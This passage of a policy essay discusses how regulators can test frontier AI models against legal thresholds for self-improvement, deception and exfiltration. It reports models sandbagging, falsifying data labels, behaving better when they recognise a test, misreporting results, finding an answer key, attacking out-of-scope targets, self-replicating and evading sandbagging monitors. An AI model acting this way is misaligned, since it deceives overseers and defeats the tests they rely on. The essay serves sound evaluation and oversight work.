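For large n, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table gives the limit for several test sizes, and the number of successes expected in a thousand uses of a model at that limit.

| Runs without a success | Upper limit on the success rate | Successes in 1,000 uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
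| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 0.15 |

Thirty clean runs are thus compatible with a model that succeeds almost once in every ten attempts. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but rates too low for a small test to detect can still matter. A model that succeeds in 0.1% of runs would show no successes in a 30-run test 97% of the time, yet would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand uses. To be 95% confident that the chance of any success in a thousand uses was below 5%, testers would need about 58,000 clean runs.

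Some recent tests have been large enough to find rare behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research found Astra falsifying data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task. A test of 30 runs would have missed this about 95% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, which almost any test would have caught. When Apollo explained in its prompts the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

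Serious incidents can be even rarer. Anthropic found three security incidents in the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, which asked the company whether there had been any others. That is about one in 47,000, so a random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had a 98% chance of containing none of the three.

The upper limit also applies only to the conditions tested. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. With instructions that ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Even 20,000 runs with only the second set of instructions would not have measured the rate under the first.

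If a model succeeds in 15 of 30 test runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so the result cannot show whether the model is above or below a legal threshold of 50%. Narrowing that range to five percentage points either side of the score takes nearly 400 runs. Those runs should also cover many different tasks, because success on one task is weak evidence of success on others.

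### Gains from better elicitation

More runs do not help if every run limits the model in the same way. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much scores rise when testers loosen such limits. They gave models larger budgets of tokens (word fragments) and let them submit up to 999 answers to each task. The table shows the average gains for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

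| Benchmark | Subject | Change in token budget | Gain from larger budget, in points | Gain from repeated submissions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
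| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains overlap, because new submissions also use up tokens. They also vary by task. The usual budget was enough for software engineering, but on FrontierMath it left more than 11 points unmeasured. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise, because it comes from only 12 problems and differed greatly between models. The scoring was also generous, since a model got credit for its best submission even if it later replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. An ordinary user might not notice that the correct answer had been replaced.

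On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the tests did not show how good they could get. Newer models usually scored higher than older ones at large token budgets. If a legal threshold relies on a test protocol that stays the same for several years, the results may therefore understate each new generation's abilities by more than the last.

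Feedback made a large difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it was not. An agent that tries to break into a computer can see whether it got in, while a researcher with a new idea may wait months to find out whether it works. A test that allows only one attempt is therefore likely to understate hacking ability more than research judgement.

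Better tools can raise a model's score long after it is tested. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a study of 72 runs on tasks about other people's beliefs and goals, weaker models' scores rose substantially when stronger models wrote scaffolds for them.

The gains shrank as the weaker model improved, because it made fewer errors that a scaffold could correct. An old model can exceed its test result without any change to its weights if a newer model writes better software for it. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, which the developer cannot withdraw.

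Testers also have limited time, so a test can understate what a model can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds that depend on elicitation, and that it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models. A company that wanted to automate its research could spend far more. The same paper cites an audit of 4,766 published evaluations, in which the median study used models and methods almost 11 points behind the frontier on a capability index. But it also cites a controlled study with 62,808 observations, in which the choice of scaffold had little effect on measured safety when the test format stayed the same. Poor elicitation is probably a bigger problem for tests of skill than for some tests of behaviour.

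Developers can lower a model's test score themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic announced safeguards that would silently degrade some of Fable 5's answers on subjects such as AI chip design, to slow research on self-improvement. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) objected to corrupting a model's replies without the user's knowledge, and reports that Anthropic reversed the policy after an outcry from researchers. An outside tester with only the public version would have measured a weakened model on the subjects that a self-improvement trigger covers. Testers therefore need access to the version without safeguards and a written statement of any hidden safeguards in the public one.

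### Attempts to detect sandbagging

A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which is known as sandbagging. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a 2025 report from Apollo Research, reported that GPT-5 sometimes did this to avoid losing capabilities that it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly affected how often it deceived anyone, so the finding shows that a model can sandbag to serve a goal, but doesn't show that it does so routinely.

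*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect models trained to underperform on certain tests. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained this way, and a second team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It had missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. After another 80 hours with permission to train them, it classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than tossing a coin for each model would get on average.

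Restoring the hidden ability was much easier than detecting that someone had hidden it. When the evaluators trained a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of the test task, it returned to full performance every time. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

A regulator applying a capability trigger needs to know what a model can do, so it should use the higher score whether the first one was low because of sandbagging or poor elicitation. The regulator would need to determine the cause only under a rule that punishes sandbagging itself. A law could therefore require testers to train the model briefly on examples of the task before they accept a low score.

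Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy has limits. Their two sandbagging models had learned a simple habit of underperforming, and a model that underperformed in pursuit of its own goals might be harder to correct. Both models came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The tests had clear right answers, but a correct demonstration of an open-ended research project is hard to write. Training on other tasks did not correct the underperformance.

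OpenAI reports in a recent system card that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without setting off monitors designed to catch it. OpenAI notes that it is hard to tell from a model's actions alone whether poor work is deliberate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company's monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). This is mild evidence against a tendency to sandbag, but a clean result from a monitor with a known detection rate would be much stronger evidence.

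### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than usual, which can make the result misleading even if the model hides no skill. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the clearest sign of this so far, from an experiment on cheating. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions added that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the fall in Fable 5.2's rate is too large to dismiss as chance.

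Models are recognizing tests more often, though the figures depend on the method. Apollo counted the runs in which a model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. At the same reasoning effort, the share was 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for Astra, and Astra reached 50.6% at maximum effort. Anthropic has also looked for signs of awareness inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored high on this measure in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three recent models.

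These percentages are not comparable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured. For instance, a model may respond to the format of a question without detecting its purpose.

There is less agreement on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In tests of models that control robots, *SayDo* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may make the model more careful, or the most artificial scenarios may also be the easiest to handle safely. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a simulated test, but then carried out the unsafe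 instruction. Anthropic likewise reported only modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5, even though that model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier ones. Fable 5.2 is newer than Sonnet 5 and may well behave differently.

OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by making its test resemble ordinary work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final step in a simulation. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%, which might have explained Astra's better behaviour. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is good evidence that the awareness the models expressed does not explain the improvement, though awareness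 they did not express still could.

A simple calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and never misbehaves in those. The rate that testers observe is then

observed rate = (1 − a) × rate when unaware.

If a model avoids a behaviour whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises half of its tests, its real rate of that behaviour is twice the observed rate. If it recognises 95%, the real rate is 20 times the observed rate, so an observed 0.5% would mean a real rate of 10%. Testers can correct for this only if they know what share of tests the model recognises, and counting how often it mentions being tested gives them only a minimum for that share.

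Regulators can at least find out which tests models easily recognize as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides software that measures how reliably models can tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. A regulator could run this check on an official test before giving its results legal force, and again with each new generation of models.

### Why deception tests suffer most

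A test of skill is still useful if the model recognises that it is being tested. A model that knows it is taking a programming test usually still tries to pass, and training it on a demonstration can bring out much of the ability it holds back. Recognition is a bigger problem for a test of deception, which measures how the model chooses to behave. A deceptive model that recognises the test has a strong reason to act honestly, and if it does, its performance can't be distinguished from an honest model's.

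Training a model on demonstrations would not help testers find out whether it tends to deceive. Training on examples of good programming may bring out an ability the model already had, but training on examples of lying could make it a liar. The testers would then be measuring the effect of their own training instead of the model's original tendency.

Deception tests become less informative as models gain situational awareness, which would also help them deceive their overseers. Suppose an honest model always passes a deception test, and a deceptive one passes only when it recognises the test. If the deceptive model recognises half of such tests, a pass doubles the odds that a model is honest, since an honest model is twice as likely to pass. If it recognises 95% of them, a pass raises the odds by only about 5%.

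Developers and testers have begun to discount their own results for this reason. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that placed Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme situations, such as an opportunity for blackmail. It explained that the model had often recognised the tests, and that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year later, Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, given the model's high awareness of being tested and the three-day testing period.

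*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises the same doubt about OpenAI and Apollo's training against covert actions. It concludes that developers should narrow their safety claims once they know that a model's behaviour depends on the test setting. For example, a developer could defend the claim that "the model deceived nobody in these 500 scenarios, half of which it recognised as tests", but not the claim that "the model is honest".

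A model's recognition of a test undermines a positive result much less than a negative one. A model that lies in a test it has recognised may be playing along with what it takes for fiction, but the lie at least shows that recognising the test did not stop it. Testers can also overlook a lie even when they have the evidence. In peralice's first runs, Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that the few alarms looked like faults in the grading software, but closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

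### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test can be large and thorough, and go unrecognised by the model, but still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language models and distinguishes several aspects of it. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of an ability, ecological validity if it corresponds well to real settings, and predictive validity if its results forecast later performance.

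A test of self-replication that hands the model its weights has poor content validity, because it leaves out the hardest stage, which is obtaining them. A test on an undefended computer has poor ecological validity. Nobody has established the predictive validity of any test of self-improvement, deception or exfiltration, because that would require comparing the scores of many models with what those models later did.

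AI researchers have mostly skipped these questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they tend to report benchmark results as if these were the capability itself. If a model does well on mathematics problems, they credit it with mathematical reasoning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Llama 3 70B, an older model, had scored 93% on a difficult set of school science questions and over 80% on a test of multi-step reasoning, but did surprisingly poorly on tasks in small invented languages. The paper's preferred explanation is that at least some of the benchmarks never required the ability they were named after.

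Leaked test material causes a similar error. Suppose a test has 50 questions, a model could solve 60% of them unaided, and the answers to ten are in its training data. It will get those ten right and about 24 of the other 40, for a score of 68%. If the legal threshold is 65%, the model crosses it only because of the leak. Agents can also look for answers during a test. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and found the answer key.

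In tests of behaviour, a leak has the opposite effect. A model that has seen a deception scenario in training may have learned the approved response, so it passes and the regulator misses the danger. OpenAI suggests treating a test much like one the model saw in training if the model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it.

A regulator can check whether test questions have leaked by keeping some private and comparing a model's scores on the private and published ones. If a model scores 80% on the published questions and 55% on new ones of the same difficulty, the lower figure is the better estimate of its skill. In tests of behaviour, the regulator should worry if the model acts worse in new scenarios than in published ones. However, each check uses up new questions or scenarios, and it cannot show a difference on a saturated test, which nearly every model passes.

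Even a valid test score may not show how a model would perform outside the test. Anthropic faced this problem with Mythos 5.1, when a version without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to doubt the score, but a test with human targets would have been the obvious next step. The company was also free to discount a result that might have obliged it to do more.

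A single striking result needs the same scrutiny. After finding an alarming transcript, Anthropic asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would then behave as it did in the audit. If either answer is no, the transcript still shows what the model can do, but it's weak evidence of what will happen in real use.

### Several lines of evidence

Defenders of testing can reply that nobody has to rely on a single score. METR's recent assessments of Anthropic's models draw on several kinds of evidence. In September, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.1's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of its staff, trends from earlier models, and a few tests of its own over ten working days. The interview may show that the model is less useful in practice than its score on a leaked benchmark suggests, and an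 unexpected success on a new task may show that staff have underestimated it.

This reply is strong as long as the claim is limited to a specific model and version, ability, set of conditions and date. METR's judgement of Mythos 5 covered projects "spanning multiple weeks" and left open whether the model could automate shorter ones. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report likewise limited its conclusions mainly to the situation in early summer of that year. Anthropic gave METR and an internal review team the passages it removed from the public version.

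The lines of evidence must also be independent enough that a single error would not affect them all. Most of METR's information about Mythos 5.1 came from Anthropic, including all 212 scores. If the company had failed to bring out the model's full abilities, the error would have affected all of those scores and probably the staff's impressions too. METR's own tests were more independent, but there were few of them. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. That judgment fairly reflects what such evidence supports, and whether it is good enough depends on the legal consequences attached to it.

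### How much certainty each legal use needs

Decision theory offers a rough guide. Let C be the cost of acting against a harmless model, and H the harm from failing to act against a dangerous one. If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, acting is better on average when q × H is greater than (1 − q) × C, or

q > C / (C + H).

Suppose H is 1,000 units, and a needless notification does 1 unit of harm, a needless round of further tests 50 and a needless prohibition 1,000. A regulator should then require notification once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1%, further testing above about 5%, and prohibition above 50%. The figures are invented, and the formula overstates the case for notification because a notice prevents no harm by itself, but the example shows why one standard of proof cannot suit all three measures.

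The dispute over AI risk makes the most difference to prohibition. If the harm were 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the level for prohibition would fall from 50% to 9%, while the level for notification would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. Both notification levels are so low that people who disagree about the danger could still agree on a duty to notify.

The table expresses this as standards of evidence. It also covers cases where a developer wants to be released from a duty because of a low score.

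| Legal use | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|
| Notification | One genuine success, or a score whose margin of error reaches the threshold |
| Further testing | The same, or signs that a test failed to measure the model, such as recognition, leaks or a large gain from extra training |
| Prohibition | Repeated success in realistic conditions, confirmed by a second team, and evidence that safeguards would not contain the danger |
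| Exemption from a duty | Many clean runs with full elicitation, supported by separate lines of evidence, for one version of the model and a limited time |

Exempting a model is the hardest decision to justify with a test result, because it requires an upper bound on what the model can do. A thousand test runs in which the model never succeeds may be enough if one success would do little harm and someone would notice it, but not if the first success could be irreversible, as when a model escapes. A safety margin can allow for some of the error in a test of skill, but it cannot make up for a deception test that the model has learned to recognise.

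Prohibition requires strong evidence mainly because a mistaken ban can do serious harm. A short pause while testers repeat an experiment does less harm than a permanent ban, so it needs less proof. Blocking an open-weight release should also take less evidence than blocking other releases, since a mistaken refusal only delays publication and the weights cannot be recalled once they are published.

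Under these standards, Anthropic would have had to notify the regulator of its inconclusive result on manipulation and arrange a better test, ideally with human participants, because the score was within the threshold range. It would not have had to withdraw the model, since a saturated test on simulated people is far weaker evidence than a prohibition requires.

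## Where to set the line and how to keep it current

Even with good evidence about a model, a regulator can't act on it until someone has decided how much of an ability is too much. Regulators can set that limit by working back from the amount of risk society will tolerate, or by relying on the judgement of people who know the models well.

### Working back from a tolerated risk

Koessler and colleagues recommend going from a tolerated risk, through a model of the harm, to a level of ability. An invented example for self-replication shows what this involves. If the regulator fears an escape that kills 1,000 people, the yearly risk is roughly

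R = N × t × s × h,

where N is the number of frontier models in use, t the chance that any one of them tries to escape in a given year, s the chance that the attempt succeeds, and h the chance that a successful escape ends in the disaster. The highest acceptable success rate is therefore

s = R / (N × t × h).

If there are 20 models, t and h are both 1%, and the tolerated risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, then s is 0.0001 / (20 × 0.01 × 0.01), or 5%. The trigger would apply to any model that escapes in more than 5% of attempts on a realistic test.

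The regulator knows only N with any confidence. Honest analysts today could put t and h both ten times higher or both ten times lower than assumed. If both are ten times higher, the threshold falls to 0.05%. If both are ten times lower, it rises to 500%, so even a model certain to succeed would be acceptable.

The tolerated risk is a political choice, and regulators have set very different limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances, and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Under the Swiss limit, the acceptable success rate in the example would be 1 in 2 million, and testers would need about six million runs without a success to show that a model was below it.

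The limit also depends on how many kinds of accident it covers. US rocket launch regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. A legislature that wanted one limit for loss of control would have to divide it among self-improvement, deception and exfiltration, or estimate their joint risk.

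To narrow the range, a regulator would need to know how often models try to escape without being asked, how often staff catch them, and what escaped copies go on to do. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which for escapes would include failed attempts and incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Neither companies nor governments could do the calculation well alone because, as they also point out, companies know how people use their models, while governments have the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points.

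The method suits exfiltration best, because testers can at least measure s. It suits self-improvement worst, because analysts cannot multiply the probabilities of the steps to disaster without first agreeing on what those steps are. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of self-improvement do not yet exist.

### Setting the level by judgement

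Experts can skip the calculation and name the level that would worry them. This is quicker, and companies have set most of their thresholds this way so far. But an expert who picks 5% is still accepting some combination of t and h without stating it, and a second expert may pick 5% for a different ability that is a hundred times less likely to cause harm. Koessler and colleagues count consistency between abilities as one of the main advantages of starting from risk.

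A company would find it harder to understate the risk if different assessors estimated each step. In the example, one group would estimate t and another h, and neither would know what the threshold would be.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should inform the choice of level but not determine it, at least until the estimates improve. The same approach seems right for a statute. A regulator could publish the expert panel's level with the values of t and h that would justify it, so that critics could challenge those assumptions and the regulator could correct them using evidence from later incidents.

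Older industries often set two limits on risk. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two limits, the operator must reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Adding a lower limit makes the exact position of the upper one less important, because the developer of a model just below the upper limit still has duties.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

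The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses two limits of this kind, a yellow line and a red line, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, and has applied them to all three abilities. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone and are suitable for routine use with monitoring. Models above it need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is above the red line, its developer should suspend development or release. The 2025 edition covered 18 models.

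For deception, the yellow line is an honesty score of 0.4. The score is the share of cases in which a model gave the same answer to a neutral question as it did under pressure to say something else. No model crossed the line, with scores ranging from 0.45 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.94 for Claude 4 Sonnet. A model could contradict its own belief in 59% of these cases and still be in the green zone.

A second deception test measured how readily models underperform when told to reach a chosen low score. The yellow line is again at 0.4, and the researchers describe some models as close to it. But their published formula for converting results to this scale cannot give a value below about 0.85, so it probably contains a mistake. A law that used both the threshold and the formula would not apply to any model.

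The test for "uncontrolled AI R&D" measures how much more often a model gives in to harmful requests when told it is unmonitored than when told it is monitored. The score is 1 minus that increase, with a yellow line at 0.8. The test does not measure research skill, so a model that could run a research laboratory by itself would be in the green zone if it behaved the same way in both conditions. DeepSeek-R1 gave in to 13% of attempts when monitored and 35% when unmonitored, which puts it at 0.78, just across the line. The researchers still report in their summary that no model crossed it. They gave more weight to a second experiment, which they considered closer to real AI development and in which DeepSeek-R1 showed no such increase.

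In the self-replication test, each model ran a service under heavy load, with tools to start more copies of itself but no instruction to do so. Qwen-2.5-72B copied itself in all ten trials and always made more copies than the task needed. Two Claude models also copied themselves in every trial but never made too many. The score penalises excess copies heavily, so a model that copies itself every time can still get at least 0.5 out of 1. This is reasonable for judging whether a model respects limits but would be misleading as a measure of whether it can replicate, especially as the copies of closed models contained no weights and relied on the developer's servers. The researchers placed most models in the green zone for self-replication and for deception, and some reasoning models in the yellow zone.

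They chose the yellow lines mainly by looking at the scores, and call them a preliminary reference. For deception, they also mention human expert baselines and safety requirements, but give no calculation that leads from these to 0.4. They concluded that existing tests could not reliably define a red line for deception or AI research, so the red line, which has the most serious consequence, has no numerical threshold in either area and experts would have to judge those cases.

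The February 2026 edition covered newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and changed many of the tests. In the deception tests, a Qwen model's dishonesty rate rose by about 30 points after the researchers trained it further on data with only 1% flawed medical examples. A similar loss would take a model with an honesty score of 0.65 from well inside the green zone to below the yellow line. A threshold for behaviour therefore needs a margin for changes that customers make to a model after it is tested. The new experiments on AI research studied agents that add to their own memory and tools. Cheating and unsafe reuse of tools persisted, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection. The researchers also added a self-replication scenario in which the model is under constant threat of termination.

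The 2025 overview table placed each risk in a zone, while the 2026 table only describes the tests. Changing the tests makes sense for research, but makes it difficult to tell from the two editions whether models moved closer to a line. A regulator would have to keep some tests unchanged long enough to compare results.

Separate thresholds can also miss a model that is just below each of them. The European chemical directive handles this by adding up the fractions of each threshold reached, and an AI law could do the same. A model at 70% of the threshold for self-replication and 60% of the threshold for stealth would total 1.3 and meet the trigger. Addition is only a rough rule, because abilities may multiply each other's danger, but it is better than treating the model as safe on both counts.

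### How much warning a safety margin gives

If a measured ability doubles every D months, and the regulator sets the threshold at 1/m of the level thought dangerous, the time between the two is

warning = D × log₂(m).

The February edition of the Shanghai framework cited METR's finding that the time horizon of AI agents doubled about every seven months. By November, the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. The table shows how much warning there would be at each of these rates and at twice the current pace.

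| Threshold as a share of the dangerous level | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7 months | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 1/4 | 14 months | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 1/8 | 21 months | 10.8 months | 5.4 months |

The regulator then has to compare the warning time with the time a response takes. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute took up to two months to secure its own test environment further, and a developer's safeguards could easily take as long. Adding a month for a decision brings the total to about five and a half months. At a doubling time of seven months, a threshold at 1/1.7 of the dangerous level would have been enough. At 3.6 months, the threshold has to be at 1/2.9, and at 1.8 months, at 1/8.3. If the threshold is written as 1/m of the dangerous level, each halving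 of the doubling time squares the required m.

Slower responses quickly become impractical. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a developer may use a model for internal research. Lorica doubts that public use would reveal the risks of giving a model access to research tools. A nine-month wait would also require an m of 5.7 at the current pace and 32 at twice that pace.

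These figures assume that the regulator measures the ability correctly and that the ability grows smoothly. The human times used to estimate the horizon could be systematically off by a factor of up to 2.3, and covering that error would raise m from 2.9 to about 6.6. Abilities also grow in jumps, because companies finish and adopt models one at a time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon about 2.4 times as long as its predecessor's. If the threshold were set at half the dangerous level, a jump of that size could put one model below the threshold and the next above the dangerous level, without warning.

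The formula also works only for quantities that can keep doubling, which rules out percentages. A regulator could use the odds of success instead. In Palisade's self-replication test, success rose from 16% to 81% between two Claude models released about three months apart. The odds rose about 22-fold, doubling every three weeks. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but no realistic margin would give much warning at that pace. For exfiltration, the law may therefore have to require safeguards before models come near the threshold.

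### Numbers and descriptions

A numeric threshold such as "a 50% time horizon of 40 hours" lets a company predict when the law will apply and a court check whether it applied. But it is tied to one test, which goes out of date when models solve nearly all its tasks. A described ability, such as "can carry out most of the work of developing a more capable model", can stay in the law when the tests change, but leaves more room for argument over whether a given model has it.

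Legislators can combine a description of the ability with a numerical threshold, as the EU AI Act does for general capability. The statute would describe the ability, and a regulator would set a test score above which it presumes that a model has that ability. A developer could contest the presumption, and the regulator could still act against a dangerous model with a low score.

The Frontier Model Forum mentions another option, the outcome-based threshold, which starts from an intolerable outcome and the scenarios that could produce it. Testers then ask whether the model would make one of those scenarios possible. For exfiltration, one scenario might be that a model obtains its weights from a protected server and keeps a copy running elsewhere for a week. This scenario is concrete enough to test and does not depend on any one benchmark, though people would still disagree about how well protected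 the server should be.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Self-improvement most needs a precise definition, because campaigners already want governments to restrict it. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), the policy director of the Future of Life Institute demands immediate limits. Lorica doubts that governments could enforce a ban without a clear definition, and asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results.

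The answers depend on which definition of recursive self-improvement a law adopts. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, complains that people now use the term for any automation of AI research. In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used it to mean a system rewriting the algorithm it runs on. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, gives an everyday definition between the two: a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance.

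| Definition | Agent improves a training pipeline on request | Agent runs experiments that people direct | Model designs its successor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any automation of AI research | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Building better versions without human guidance | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Rewriting its own running algorithm | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered if the successor is a separate model |

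The broadest definition covers the daily work of every leading developer, while the narrowest covers almost nothing any of them does. The middle definition depends on what "guidance" means. Scribner reports that, according to an employee, OpenAI has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments under human direction. A company could stay outside the law by having one employee approve 480 such experiments in an eight-hour day, spending one minute on each.

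Lorica separates a bounded improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. This distinction captures what people fear, but it doesn't settle how to classify Lorica's first example, a faster training pipeline. The pipeline is a bounded piece of engineering, and it also speeds up the training of every later model.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is trying to define the boundary for recursive self-improvement. It started a project in August 2026 with the Future of Life Institute and a grant of $875,000, according to *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses how to tell routine development from true self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configurations are promising to regulate because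 an inspector can look up what a model has permission to do in a company's systems. But the boundary is far from settled. The Institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. The question matters in law because a model that helps to train its successor has not literally improved itself, since the successor has different weights. If a statute covered only a model that "improves itself", a developer could avoid the rule by having one model improve another and swapping their roles the next month. A better subject for the rule is the company's whole research operation, including its models, tools and staff.

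Salvaggio also quotes a technical paper's argument that every improvement loop assumes some signal can replace human judgement. It may therefore be more practical for inspectors to check which decisions a company has handed to an automatic signal than to ask whether its system is recursive. Those decisions could include which question to study, whether a result is good, and whether a new model may replace the old one.

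Huxiu's Chinese commentary *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI begins to build itself") proposes five tiers rather than a single boundary. Ordinary research assistance would carry no extra duties. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal would require isolation and logs. A system that forms its own hypotheses and modifies its structure would face limits on its resources and compulsory outside tests. One that does most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. The last tier is complete self-improvement, and the commentary would in principle ban its unsupervised development. It would also prevent any one system from carrying out the whole self-improvement cycle alone, for example by having a different system evaluate the changes.

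The tiers lower the stakes of disputes, since a mistake moves a company one step instead of from freedom to prohibition, but they also create more boundaries to argue about. Many agents already propose and test their own changes, so leading developers might be in the third tier on the first day. That would be acceptable if the consequence were outside testing, but the regulator would need enough testers.

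### Training around the test

A legal trigger gives companies a reason to want low scores on tests where they would usually want high ones. A developer could train a model to do badly on the kind of task in the official test while staying capable at other tasks. It could divide the work between two models, one good at ideas and one at engineering, so that neither reaches the threshold. Or it could submit a model with a poor scaffold and give its own staff a better scaffold.

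Test scores can be misleading even without bad intent. Salvaggio notes that companies train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and that benchmarks tend to consist of questions with such answers. Scores can therefore rise faster than the harder-to-check abilities required for self-improvement. The trigger then comes too early, whereas deliberate underperformance makes it come too late.

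A regulator can look for manipulation by comparing the official score with other evidence. If a model's results on twenty related benchmarks suggest a horizon of 60 hours but the official test gives 38, just below a threshold of 40, the gap justifies a closer look. A cluster of companies just below the threshold would also be suspicious, although some may have deliberately stopped there, which is one purpose of the law. To keep companies from evading the threshold by dividing work between models, the regulator should test the combination of models and tools that each company's own staff use.

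### Secret questions and fair treatment

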